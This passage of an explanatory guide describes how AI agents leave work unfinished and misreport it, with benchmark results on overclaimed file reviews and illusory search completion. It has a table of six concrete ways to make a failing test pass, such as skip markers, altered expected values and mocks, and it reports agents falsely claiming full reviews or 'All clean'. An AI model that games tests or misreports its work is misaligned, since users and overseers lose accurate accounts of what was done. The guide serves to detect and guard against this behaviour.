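The researchers did the same for all 12 dead parts, and the results never changed. They also emptied a method in three parts that were in use, including the Claude example, and some tests failed each time. The absent parts had no method to empty. A user can try this on one important function without special tools, and some testing tools do it across a whole program.

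The experiment covers one task and two models in the same product, so seven runs out of 11 isn't an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. A component library may also be unusually prone to it, because the agent can put working code in the demo instead. The table also doesn't show that the warning works. Claude bypassed the library only when the prompt lacked the warning, but the two prompts differed in other ways, and GPT-5.5 bypassed the library under both.

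The scores for the runs without tests also depend partly on the demo that the researchers had to write for each library. At first, one demo supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked. When the researchers removed the navigation from the demo, that run's score fell from 170 to 148. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the audit and the ablation used demos that the agents had built.

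### Searching for placeholder text

The easiest check for unfinished work is to search the code for words such as "TODO", "not implemented" and "placeholder". This finds functions that stop with a "not implemented" error and comments noting that work remains. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 comments that mentioned both AI-generated code and a known shortcoming. The shortcoming was an unfinished requirement in 17 of them and missing or inadequate testing in another 17, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code".

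These comments appear only where somebody admitted the gap. The invoice program sets "rate", the exchange rate, to 0.9137 with no comment, so there is no word to search for. Searching for numbers instead would turn up every tax rate, time limit and column width in the program. The agent that invented trial data did leave comments, but they used words like "reconstruct" and "assuming". A longer list of search terms would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. Even "placeholder" can raise one, because it is the ordinary name for the grey hint text in a web form. It helps to search only the lines that the agent added or changed.

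A program can recognise some gaps by their pattern even when they contain no telltale words, such as empty functions. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes a project whose checker stops the work when code uses a random-number generator to fill a variable whose name suggests model output. This rule has caught real cases, but it would miss a fixed number or an invented table.

Searching for a function's name can show that nothing calls it, but finding a caller doesn't prove that the function runs. The caller may itself be unused, as it was in the audit of 25 modules. A reviewer has to trace the calls from the program's entry point, or remove the function's body and see whether anything changes.

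### Exposing stand-in data

The most direct way to check whether a program uses a real source is to change what the source returns. *BackendForge* (2026), which tests agents on writing server programs, provides simulated calendar, delivery and payment services that the agent's program must call over the network. Unlike a mock that the agent puts inside its own tests, these services are outside the delivered program, so the person running the test controls what they return.

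The company could test the invoice import in the same way. It could connect the program to a simulated exchange-rate service that returns 0.5 and import an invoice for 10 dollars. The result should be 5.00 euros. If it is still 9.14, the program is not using the rate from the service.

A separate check is to disconnect the service, after clearing any stored rates, since a program may legitimately store the day's rate for reuse. The program should then stop or report that it cannot convert the amount. If it still produces 9.14 without a warning, it contains a fixed rate or a silent fallback. A program with a silent fallback would pass the first check, because it uses the service whenever the service responds. A program that calls the service but doesn't use the response might stop when disconnected, but it would fail the first check.

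Even if the action record shows a call to the live service, that doesn't prove the program used the data it returned. The Earth science project fails any run in which an agent retrieves data at least three times but calculates no statistics from it. It also bans synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that can't reach its source must report a failure and name what is missing. With this rule, a tester who disconnects the source knows to expect that failure.

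If there is no outside service, the tester can change the input and check whether the output changes. A badly broken web page would expose an HTML validator that always returns true, and two very different journal entries should not get the same summary. In an application that displays records from a database, the tester can change one record and reload the screen. Randomly generated stand-in data needs another check, because it may change even when the input doesn't. Running the program twice on the same input should normally give the same result, unless the calculation is meant to involve chance.

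The invented trial data would pass all of these checks, because the agent's program calculated the combined effect from its table, and changing a number in the table would change the result. To find the problem, someone has to trace each number back to the published trial it supposedly came from.

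## Bulk tasks done in part and reported as complete

An agent can import 180 of 240 invoices and handle each of the 180 correctly. Testing the program on one more invoice would show nothing wrong, because the only fault is that the agent never ran it on the other 60. The same can happen when an agent reviews files, converts records or reads sources.

Bulk tasks encourage partial work because each item takes about as much effort as the last but changes the result less. An agent that has read 40 of a program's 100 files can write a convincing one-page review of all 100. Skipped items are harder to notice in a review than in a database. A database of invoices should have an entry for every invoice, but a review mainly mentions files with problems, so the reader can't tell whether an unmentioned file is sound or the agent never opened it.

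### Why agents stop early

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, recorded 1,053 runs that did not reach every required outcome. In 744 of them (71%), the agent declared itself finished, while only 219 reached the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that finished early had done some of the work, and the paper's main explanation is that they didn't find the route to the rest. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from incomplete runs.

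Running out of room matters more in other tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long search can fill it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) gave agents 540 questions that each depended on finding a particular paper. On 277 questions, agents using keyword search answered wrongly without opening the right paper, even though it had appeared in their search results. The context window filled up in 143 of these cases and the agent used up its turns in 24, but in the other 110 it stopped without reaching either limit.

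Agents also replace a tedious procedure with a quicker one. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open 50 files one at a time. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then handled the files in a batch. Compliance rose from 0% to 75% when Shin removed the tools that allowed such shortcuts. A batch may still include every file, so this measures broken instructions rather than missing items, and the models are now old. But nine people who read only the agents' text could not identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the instruction.

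### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built their test, OverclaimBench, around reviews that the agents could finish. They ran eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent had to write a one-page brief on a collection of files.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The program stores full card numbers |
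| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A check covers only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup reports success while failing |

Each model ran each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The proofs, the longest collection, filled 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models, and the other collections filled 27% or less.

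To decide whether an agent had looked at a file, the researchers checked whether any tool output contained a line that appeared only in that file. If so, they counted the file as touched. A text search that returned one such line was enough, so an agent could touch all 240 proofs without reading any of them in full. A file name in a folder listing did not count.

Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A run that missed one file counts the same here as a run that missed nearly all of them. In a follow-up experiment with six of the models, agents working alone touched 86.9% of the files on average, so the typical gap was smaller than the 67.9% figure may suggest. Agents that touched every file did not always read them in full. In 17.8% of those runs, they read less than half of the lines.

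### Admission, omission and overclaim

The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, so every agent had a chance to mention any gap. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files and labelled it an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim. The paper uses "omission" narrowly, to mean a gap the agent did not mention. A review counted as an explicit overclaim only if the agent claimed to have read files in full but had left at least one of them untouched.

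| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and overclaims as "misleading". Together, these made up 80.4% of incomplete reviews and about 55% of all reviews. The share among incomplete reviews ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading report also varied by model. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 runs and made a false claim in only 8, while Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 runs and falsely claimed a full review in the other 36.

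In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other false claims were closer to the truth and probably harder to doubt. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 files and wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". It found three of the four planted defects, and the fourth was in a file it had never opened.

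The researchers had the judging model assess each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a review was an omission or an overclaim, so the 80.4% figure is more reliable than its breakdown into those two categories. The repeats test only the judge's consistency, so its verdicts could still be wrong.

The researchers warn against applying their rates to agentic work in general. They used only five scenarios, which they developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and this may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. They chose large collections, nested folders and defects spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. OverclaimBench is therefore good evidence that current agents will misreport a long review they could have finished, but it doesn't show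 how often they do so in everyday use. False claims also occur in ordinary developer sessions. The researchers suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, though they did not test this.

### What the unread files concealed

Smyth and colleagues planted defects because an agent might sensibly skip files that don't matter. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that didn't mention the files they skipped missed 42.0%, and those that overclaimed missed 58.2%.

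Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, at 76.8%. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot, which may partly explain the high rate. Their users at least knew that the review was partial. The other rates also mix easy and hard scenarios, so part of the difference between 58.2% and 32.4% may come from the tasks rather than from the unread files.

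Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when their tools' output had included every line needed to recognise the problem, and 1.8% when at least one of those lines was missing. Reading the relevant lines was not always enough. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it sometimes restated the wrong step correctly and then certified the proof.

### Dividing the work among subagents

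Some tools let an agent hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, which report back to it. This seems a natural way to handle a task with too many items. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents in half the runs and forbade it in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
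| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Users were less likely to receive a misleading review when the agent delegated to subagents, even though the last row shows that a larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Fewer reviews were incomplete, and multiplying the last two rows gives about 276 misleading reviews out of 600 without subagents and 183 with them. The number of reviews that admitted a gap fell even more sharply, from about 66 to 12. Delegation may have completed many of the reviews that would otherwise have admitted a gap, in which case the two sets of incomplete reviews are not directly comparable. Either way, when a delegated review did have a gap, the agent almost never mentioned it.

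### Searches without a list of items

An agent reviewing files can count them in the folder, but an agent searching the web usually has no list of the items it should find. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 research tasks, many of which require finding every item that meets certain conditions. One task is to list all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. An agent that stops finding new countries has to decide whether it has found them all or hasn't looked in the right place.

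The researchers could measure the gap because they had prepared the correct answers. If G is the set of correct answers and S is the set the agent submits, then

recall = (number of items in both S and G) ÷ (number of items in G).

If there are eight such countries and the agent lists six, recall is 6/8, or 75%. Recall resembles item coverage, but it counts items found instead of items processed, so a country that the agent examines and wrongly rejects lowers recall but not coverage. Recall also has to be read with precision, the share of submitted items that are correct, because padding a list with guesses can raise recall but lowers precision. Some agents in DeepSearchQA padded their lists this way, and others stopped too early.

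Longer lists tend to be less complete. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of searching for academic papers, the best agent's average recall was 40.5% when there were 5 to 25 papers to find and 27.8% when there were 151 to 200. The agents had limited search budgets, which probably explains part of the drop. A list can also include every item but lack information about some of them. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) asked 20 web agents to list all members of a set, such as a league or a dynasty, and fill in a table about them. In one result, the score for finding the members was 92.8 out of 100, but the score for their rows was 53.7. Both wrong and empty cells lower the row score. More searching or spending did not close the gap.

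Agents are unreliable judges of when to stop. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that each further query turned up fewer new facts, and that two of the three agents it examined, including GPT-5, tended to answer before they had enough facts. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped in a simulated store designed to steer them towards worse products. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 episodes in the hard version, and each time it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought something acceptable when a better product was on a later page. Agents often stated that they had searched enough, both when they succeeded and when they failed.

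### Illusory completion

A search can also be incomplete because the agent has not checked every condition in the question. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent treats a question as solved although some of its conditions are unverified or false. They collected 215 questions with at least three independent conditions each. For every candidate answer, a language model recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed it.

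In the paper's illustration, an agent answers with the musician Drake. The search results support one condition. The agent asserts a second without evidence (a "bare assertion"), ignores a result that contradicts a third (an "overlooked refutation") and never addresses a fourth (a "premature exit"). The paper also describes "stagnation", in which the agent repeats fruitless searches and gives up with a condition unresolved.

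The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly. For 52.1%, its search results left at least one condition of its answer unsupported. 19.1% of its answers were correct but not fully checked. A model may know some facts from training, so an unsupported condition may still be true. But a user who sees only the final answer can't tell which conditions the agent looked up.

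Ko and colleagues then gave agents a running list of which conditions the evidence had met. For an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the share of answers with an unsupported condition fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Premature exits fell from 60% to about a third. Making the same agent search for longer reduced the share of unsupported answers nearly as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3% and took about 70 turns instead of 42. The list barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose share of unsupported answers went from 52.1% to 51.4%. Such a list can help an agent finish a task, but the user still needs to check the result.

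*StructAgent* (2026) makes that check a condition for stopping. In one example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet with the host cities of three conferences for each of seven years, 21 cells in all. The agent claimed to be done after 8. A separate component inspected the spreadsheet, sent the agent back to work, and accepted the claim only when all 21 cities were present. The request fixed the number of cells, so the component had a list to check against from the start.

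### Matching items one by one

The company can check the invoice import in much the same way. It lists the file names in the source folder and the file names stored in the database, then removes every name that appears on both lists. The 60 names left over from the folder belong to the missing files. Any name left over from the database belongs to an entry with no source file, which the agent may have invented. Names that appear more than once in the database point to files that the agent imported repeatedly.

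This requires each database entry to carry a file name or invoice number, so the company should ask for one before the agent starts. Some files, such as blank scans, may rightly have no entry. The agent can list these as rejected, with a reason for each, and all 240 file names should then appear either in the database or on that list.

A file review needs a different comparison because a file with no problems has no entry in the findings. The user can ask for one line about each file, but an agent can write a line about a file it never opened. It is safer to check the files in the folder against the action record and look for text from each one in the tools' output, as Smyth and colleagues did. They also had to collect the subagents' records, which some tools store separately, because otherwise a file that only a subagent had read would appear unread.

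For a web search, the user has no folder to compare the results with, but they can write down some items they already know should be in the answer. If three of ten are missing from the agent's list, the list is probably far from complete. If all ten are there, that is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the items a user already knows are likely to be the easy ones to find.

### Control totals

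A control total is a figure calculated from the source before the work and from the result afterwards. The simplest is a count, which here gives 240 files and 180 entries. Duplicates can make the counts match by accident, but adding up the invoice amounts would almost certainly expose the error, since the duplicated invoices are unlikely to have the same total as the missing ones. The company should add up the original amounts separately for each currency, because conversion changes them. Even the sum of the invoice numbers would work, although it means nothing in itself.

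Comparing totals is useful when the two sides share no identifier, but it is weaker than matching. A difference shows something is wrong but not which file is missing, and two errors can cancel out. Like a reference list, the source total must not come from the agent's own records.

### The auditor's completeness test

Auditors face the same problem when they check whether a company has recorded all its sales or debts. They start with the source documents and trace each one forward to the ledger. Tracing a ledger entry back to its source document instead tests whether the recorded transaction really happened, according to ACCA, a professional body for accountants.

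*AS 2315*, a standard from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, states that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor might sample shipping documents, since shipped goods should have a matching sale. To find unrecorded debts, an auditor might sample later payments, since a bill paid in January for goods that arrived in December should appear among December's debts.

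If the company picks ten entries from its invoice database and looks for the files behind them, it will find all ten. Even if it checked all 180 entries and found 180 files, it wouldn't discover a missing invoice, because an invoice that never entered the database can't be among the entries it checks. The check would still expose an invented invoice.

Tracing has to start before the step where items could have been lost. Suppose the agent first copied the invoices to a working folder and missed 60 of them. The company would find all 60 by tracing forward from the original folder, but none by starting from the working folder. If it doubts that the original folder is complete, it can start from its suppliers' emails or statements instead.

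### How many files to check

A computer can compare two lists of names in moments, so there is no reason to sample. Sampling makes sense when a person has to make each comparison, for example because the database holds no file names and somebody has to open each invoice and look for its entry.

Suppose the company draws ten files at random from the 240 in the source folder, and 60 of the 240 are missing from the database. The chance that the first file is present is 180/240. If it is, 179 of the remaining 239 files are present, and so on. The chance that all ten are present is

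(180/240) × (179/239) × … × (171/231) ≈ 0.053.

The sample therefore includes at least one missing file about 95% of the time. Smaller gaps are much harder to find.

| Files missing, out of 240 | Chance that 10 random files reveal the gap | Files needed for at least a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94.7% | 11 |
| 12 | 40.7% | 52 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 186 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 228 |

If two of the 240 files are missing, a sample of 186 leaves 54 unchecked, and the chance that both missing files are among those 54 is (54/240) × (53/239), or just under 5%. Anyone opening 186 files might as well check all 240. Finding no missing files in a sample of ten is good evidence against a large gap but very weak evidence against a small one. If a single lost invoice would matter, the company needs to match every file, even if that means having the agent add file names to the database first.

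The calculation also assumes that the checked files are chosen at random. An agent that works through a folder in order and stops early will have processed the first ten files, so checking only those would miss the skipped ones. Gaps can also cluster by subject. In one infrastructure review by Smyth and colleagues, all 22 untouched files dealt with monitoring, costs, scaling or internet addresses, and one of them held the only planted defect. Checking the last few files in the list and at least one from every subfolder, in addition to the random sample, can help catch such gaps.

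## Deleted, skipped and loosened tests

The rounding test in the invoice project fails because the program returns 9.13 instead of 9.14. An agent can make it pass by correcting the program or by changing the test. Correcting the program requires finding the fault, while changing the test usually takes one line, and the test run passes either way.

### Six ways to pass a failing test

In Python, the rounding test could consist of a single assertion inside a named function:

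`assert to_euros(10.00, 0.9137) == 9.14`

The two equals signs mean "is equal to". Each edit below makes the run pass while the program still returns 9.13.

| Edit | The test afterwards | Why the run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (no test) | Nothing checks the rounding |
| Skip marker | `@pytest.mark.skip` on the line above the test | pytest doesn't run the test |
| Looser comparison | `assert abs(to_euros(10.00, 0.9137) - 9.14) < 0.05` | Any result less than five cents away will do |
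| Altered expected value | `assert to_euros(10.00, 0.9137) == 9.13` | The test now demands the wrong answer |
| Missing assertion | `to_euros(10.00, 0.9137)` | The test runs the conversion and ignores the result |
| Mock in place of the thing under test | `to_euros = Mock(return_value=9.14)`, then the original assertion | The assertion checks the mock, and the real conversion never runs |

The altered expected value may do the most harm later, because the test now requires the wrong result. A developer who corrects the rounding next year will see this test fail and may undo the correction.

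All six edits also have legitimate uses. Deleting a test is right when the feature it checks has been removed. Some calculations produce tiny decimal errors, so their tests need a tolerance. If the company decides to drop fractions of a cent, 9.13 becomes the right answer. A test without an assertion will still fail if the program crashes. A mock of the conversion is fine in a test of the code that saves invoices, though it makes a test of the conversion worthless. The edit alone therefore doesn't prove that the agent weakened a test.

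### What agents do to tests in real projects

Developers usually change a shared project through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had left traces in 18,375 of them, such as a branch name or a line naming the agent as co-author. The researchers compared these with the other pull requests in the same project and adjusted for the size of the change.

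In a typical project, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed tests, against 45.8% of human ones. The two groups also changed them differently.

| What the pull request did | Tests of code it also changed: human | Tests of code it also changed: agent-supported | Only tests changed: human | Only tests changed: agent-supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a test | 34.5% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 46.9% |
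| Modified a test | 26.4% | 21.7% | 72.6% | 66.1% |
| Deleted a test | 4.6% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 4.6% |

The lower deletion counts in the agents' columns are some evidence against the idea that agents commonly delete tests that stand in their way. But the data include only merged pull requests, so they omit deletions that a reviewer noticed and reversed before the merge. Each pull request also counts once, however many tests it deleted.

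Many test deletions are legitimate. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of six Java programs by Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012). When a change made a test fail, developers deleted the test more often than they repaired it, usually because the code it checked was gone. This may explain why the two groups are closest on deleting tests of changed code, since anyone who removes a method has to remove its tests too. The wider gap elsewhere could mean that agents clean up outdated tests less often, letting them accumulate.

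The same group had found a similar pattern earlier in the year. In *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 633 pull requests that touched tests, from popular projects in four languages. Alongside code changes, 68.4% of the agents' pull requests added tests, against 54.8% of the human ones. Only 20.6% modified existing tests, against 43.5%, and 0.9% deleted any, against 4.8%. The deletion figures rest on just 3 agent and 14 human pull requests, and the agent and human pull requests came from different mixes of projects.

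The Java study also found that agents' pull requests removed every assertion from 458 of the 57,858 existing tests they modified (0.79%), compared with 1,658 of 336,752 (0.49%) for human pull requests. A few projects account for most of these removals, though, and Milanese and colleagues estimate that agents did worse than people in only about 22% of projects. They draw no conclusion either way. Some of the removals may be harmless, because the study counted only assertions in the test itself, and a developer can move an assertion into a helper function that the test calls. Agents did better on newly added tests, where 6.4% of theirs had no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% of the human ones.

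None of these figures captures a looser comparison or an altered expected value, since the test still has an assertion afterwards.

### Counting mocks and test files

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

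They searched the test code for new names containing words such as "mock", "fake" or "dummy". They checked 100 of the commits by hand, and 94 did add a mock. But the search can't show whether the mock was a good idea. It would count a mock of the exchange-rate service the same way as a mock of the conversion under test.

Part of the difference may also come from the projects. In those where agents were more active, the gap was narrower, at 36% against 28%. The mix of projects can affect such comparisons considerably. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all the pull requests in their Java study, agents and people changed tests almost equally often, at 60.1% and 59.4%, because agents worked mostly in projects that test less. When they compared new tests of the same length within each project, they found no clear difference between agents and people in how often the tests created mocks. But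 that estimate was imprecise and left out mocks that several tests share. Agents may well use more mocks in some languages, but it isn't established that they do so everywhere.

A count of test files is even less informative. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) studied about 33,600 agent pull requests in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* and found that the share touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise comes from OpenAI's Codex, which entered the data in May and made more than two thirds of July's pull requests. The share for Devin, the only agent in the January data, rose from 31% to 34%.

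Haque and colleagues counted a pull request if it added or modified a test file, but not if it only deleted or renamed one. An agent that loosened the rounding test would therefore raise the figure, while deleting the whole file would have the same effect on it as leaving the tests alone. The researchers caution that the presence of test files doesn't show that the tests are good.

### Assertions missing from passing tests

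An agent can also write a new test that is too weak from the start. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a payment program that may try to charge a card up to three times. The test uses a mock bank that times out on the first call and accepts the second. A correct program stops there, but a faulty one makes an unnecessary third call. Both report that the payment succeeded, so an assertion about the result passes for both. Only an assertion that the program called the bank exactly twice will expose the fault.

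Assertions like this one, which check how the program used a mock, are called mock assertions. To find out whether agents write them, Ning and colleagues took 165 test suites for Java and Python code and removed the mocks, their canned answers and the mock assertions, but left in the assertions about results. They gave three coding agents, all running the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, five minutes per suite to fill in the missing parts.

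The agents' test suites almost always passed, partly because the researchers saved a version only once all its tests passed, but they checked much less than the reference suites. In Java, the agents reproduced an average of 53% of the reference's mock assertions in full. Only 62% had a counterpart that checked the same call, so the agents apparently left out more than a third of these checks. In Python, they reproduced 42% in full but wrote nearly as many mock assertions as the reference contained, so more of the mismatches must be assertions that differed rather than missing ones.

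Before testing the agents, Ning and colleagues had increased the number of mock assertions in the Java suites from 61 to 126. The original tests thus had fewer than half of the checks expected of the agents, so the agents weren't necessarily less thorough than the people who first wrote the tests. The results do show that an agent can finish with a fully passing suite that would miss the third call to the bank. An agent that works until the tests pass gets no signal that an assertion is missing.

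### Tests that no correct program can pass

A reviewer who finds an altered test in a real project often can't tell whether the agent corrected an outdated test or hid a fault. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, removes this doubt by making the tests contradict the specification.

Suppose the written requirements call for rounding to the nearest cent, but a test passes only if the program returns 9.15 for an amount of 9.137. A program that follows the requirements returns 9.14 and fails. An agent can pass only by editing the test or writing a program that breaks the requirements, so every pass counts as a violation and nobody has to judge the agent's reasons. An honest agent would leave the test failing and report the contradiction.

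Milanese and colleagues note that agents have altered expected values or deleted tests instead of fixing the code, citing ImpossibleBench and Anthropic's report on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both sources are from 2025, so they are better evidence that agents can do this than of how often current ones do. ImpossibleBench scores are also limited because they measure how an agent behaves when an honest pass is impossible, whereas most failing tests in ordinary work have an honest fix.

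### Running the old tests on the new code

The tests as they stood before the agent began are the reference list for all six edits. The most direct check is to use them again:

1. Before the agent starts, copy the tests to a place where it can't change them, along with any helper functions, data files and settings they use.
2. Run them and save the result of each test by name.
3. When the agent has finished, make a fresh copy of its program and put the saved tests in place of the agent's versions.
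4. Run them again and compare the results test by test.

In the invoice project, the saved rounding test has no skip marker, so it runs, gets 9.13 and fails. It would also fail if the agent had made any of the other five edits, because step 3 undoes them all. The settings matter because one line in a settings file can make pytest ignore a whole folder of tests. Most projects already keep earlier versions in a version-control system, which can replace the copy in step 1 if the agent has no permission to rewrite that history.

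Some old tests will fail because of changes the task required. If the company had asked the agent to rename the conversion function, the old test would call a function that no longer exists. Somebody has to check whether a requirement explains each failure. A failure that no requirement explains points to a fault or to a change that nobody requested.

An agent that can read the tests could also pass them without doing the work, for example by returning 9.14 whenever the amount is 10.00 and the rate is 0.9137. The company can guard against this by keeping a few tests that the agent never sees. At the same rate, 40.00 dollars comes to 36.548 euros, so a hidden test could require 36.55. A program that drops the last digit would return 36.54.

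### Comparing the two test runs

You can also compare the results saved in step 2 with the agent's own test run. Suppose the project had 84 tests, all passing, and the agent added five. pytest first collects the tests (finds them in the project's files) and then runs them.

| Run | Collected | Passed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent began | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Afterwards, with the rounding test skipped | 89 | 88 | 1 |
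| Afterwards, with the rounding test deleted | 88 | 88 | 0 |

The rounding test is gone in the last row, but that row looks the best because it has more passing tests than before and none skipped. The five new tests mask the deletion in the totals, so the test lists have to be compared by name. Every test on the old list should appear on the new one, and any test that passed before should have passed again. Here the rounding test either changes from passed to skipped or is missing from the new list.

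A renamed test looks like one deletion and one addition. Milanese and colleagues handled this with a program that recognises renamed and moved tests. In a small project, a reviewer can search the new files for the old test's assertion.

Comparing names reveals deletions and skip markers but none of the other four edits, because those tests keep their names and still pass.

### Counting assertions and reading the test changes

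A program can detect a missing assertion by counting the assertions in each existing test before and after the agent's work. The rounding test's count would drop from one to zero. The program has to count each test separately because the agent's five new tests add more assertions than the rounding test lost, so a project-wide total would still rise. Milanese and colleagues recommend checking whether every modified test still contains an assertion, which takes very little work.

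This count stays at one when the agent loosens the comparison or changes the expected value. Comparing the text of the assertions catches both because the old line is gone, but it also flags many harmless edits, so someone has to read the changed assertions. In a typical Java project, about 14% of modified tests had lost or rewritten at least one assertion, and the figure was the same for agents and people.

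Helper functions can defeat both methods. If the rounding test's assertion were in a helper named "check_amount", an agent could loosen the assertion without changing the test itself. Milanese and colleagues therefore treated a test as modified when a helper it called had changed, and a reviewer should include helpers in the comparison.

Changes to tests are easier to review separately from changes to the code. When agents' pull requests in the Java study changed both, about half of the changed lines in a typical project were test code, and one altered digit is easy to miss among them. Most of that test code is probably new tests, so it helps to look first at only the edits to existing tests, their helpers and their settings, with the old and new versions side by side.

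For each edit, the reviewer asks which requirement called for it. In the invoice project, this first view contains one new line, the skip marker on the rounding test. The company asked for no change to rounding and told the agent to keep the tests passing, so no requirement justifies the marker. The reviewer can send the work back and tell the agent to remove the marker and correct the program.

The reviewer needs to read the new tests separately because there is no earlier version to compare them with. The reviewer can check that each one has an assertion and that its mocks don't replace the code it is meant to test. Mutants can help show whether the new tests would fail if the code had a fault.

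The old tests can't reveal a test that should have been updated but wasn't. On a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026), described by Milanese and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents responded to test failures, which an outdated test that still passes doesn't produce.

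## What the agent's report leaves out

The company could run the old tests on the new invoice program, match the file names and disconnect the exchange-rate service, but it will probably do so only if something makes it suspicious. The work report is often all that anyone reads, so it largely determines what gets checked. If the agent writes that the tests pass and doesn't mention that it skipped the rounding test, nobody has a reason to check the rounding.

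A report can also mislead the next agent. Long jobs often run over several sessions, or separate conversations with an agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming the work relies on records of the earlier sessions. If those records wrongly list the invoice import as complete, the next agent may calculate the year's spending from 180 invoices instead of 240.

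### Misleading with true statements

The agent could describe the invoice import without saying anything false. Suppose it reports that it imported invoices from the source folder, converted the foreign amounts to euros and ran the tests, with 88 passed and none failed. Most readers would conclude the job is finished.

The action record doesn't contradict this report, so a reader has to notice which figures are missing and ask how many invoices were in the folder and how many tests the run skipped.

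Real reports often combine true details with a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Yang and colleagues describe a conversation in which an agent had to update a pull request. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request drew on a contributor's copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main project instead, so the pull request hadn't changed.

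Another agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". That left one line, which showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The tool prints this line even when it finds problems, but the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for such problems in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Some developers used an agent in a code editor, and others used one from the command line. A language model searched each session for points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded cases that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be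 genuine.

The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, typically by announcing success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In over a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, for example when it claimed to have met a requirement that it hadn't.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share of episodes involving misreporting rose. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports per message. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 10,000 messages while the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15.

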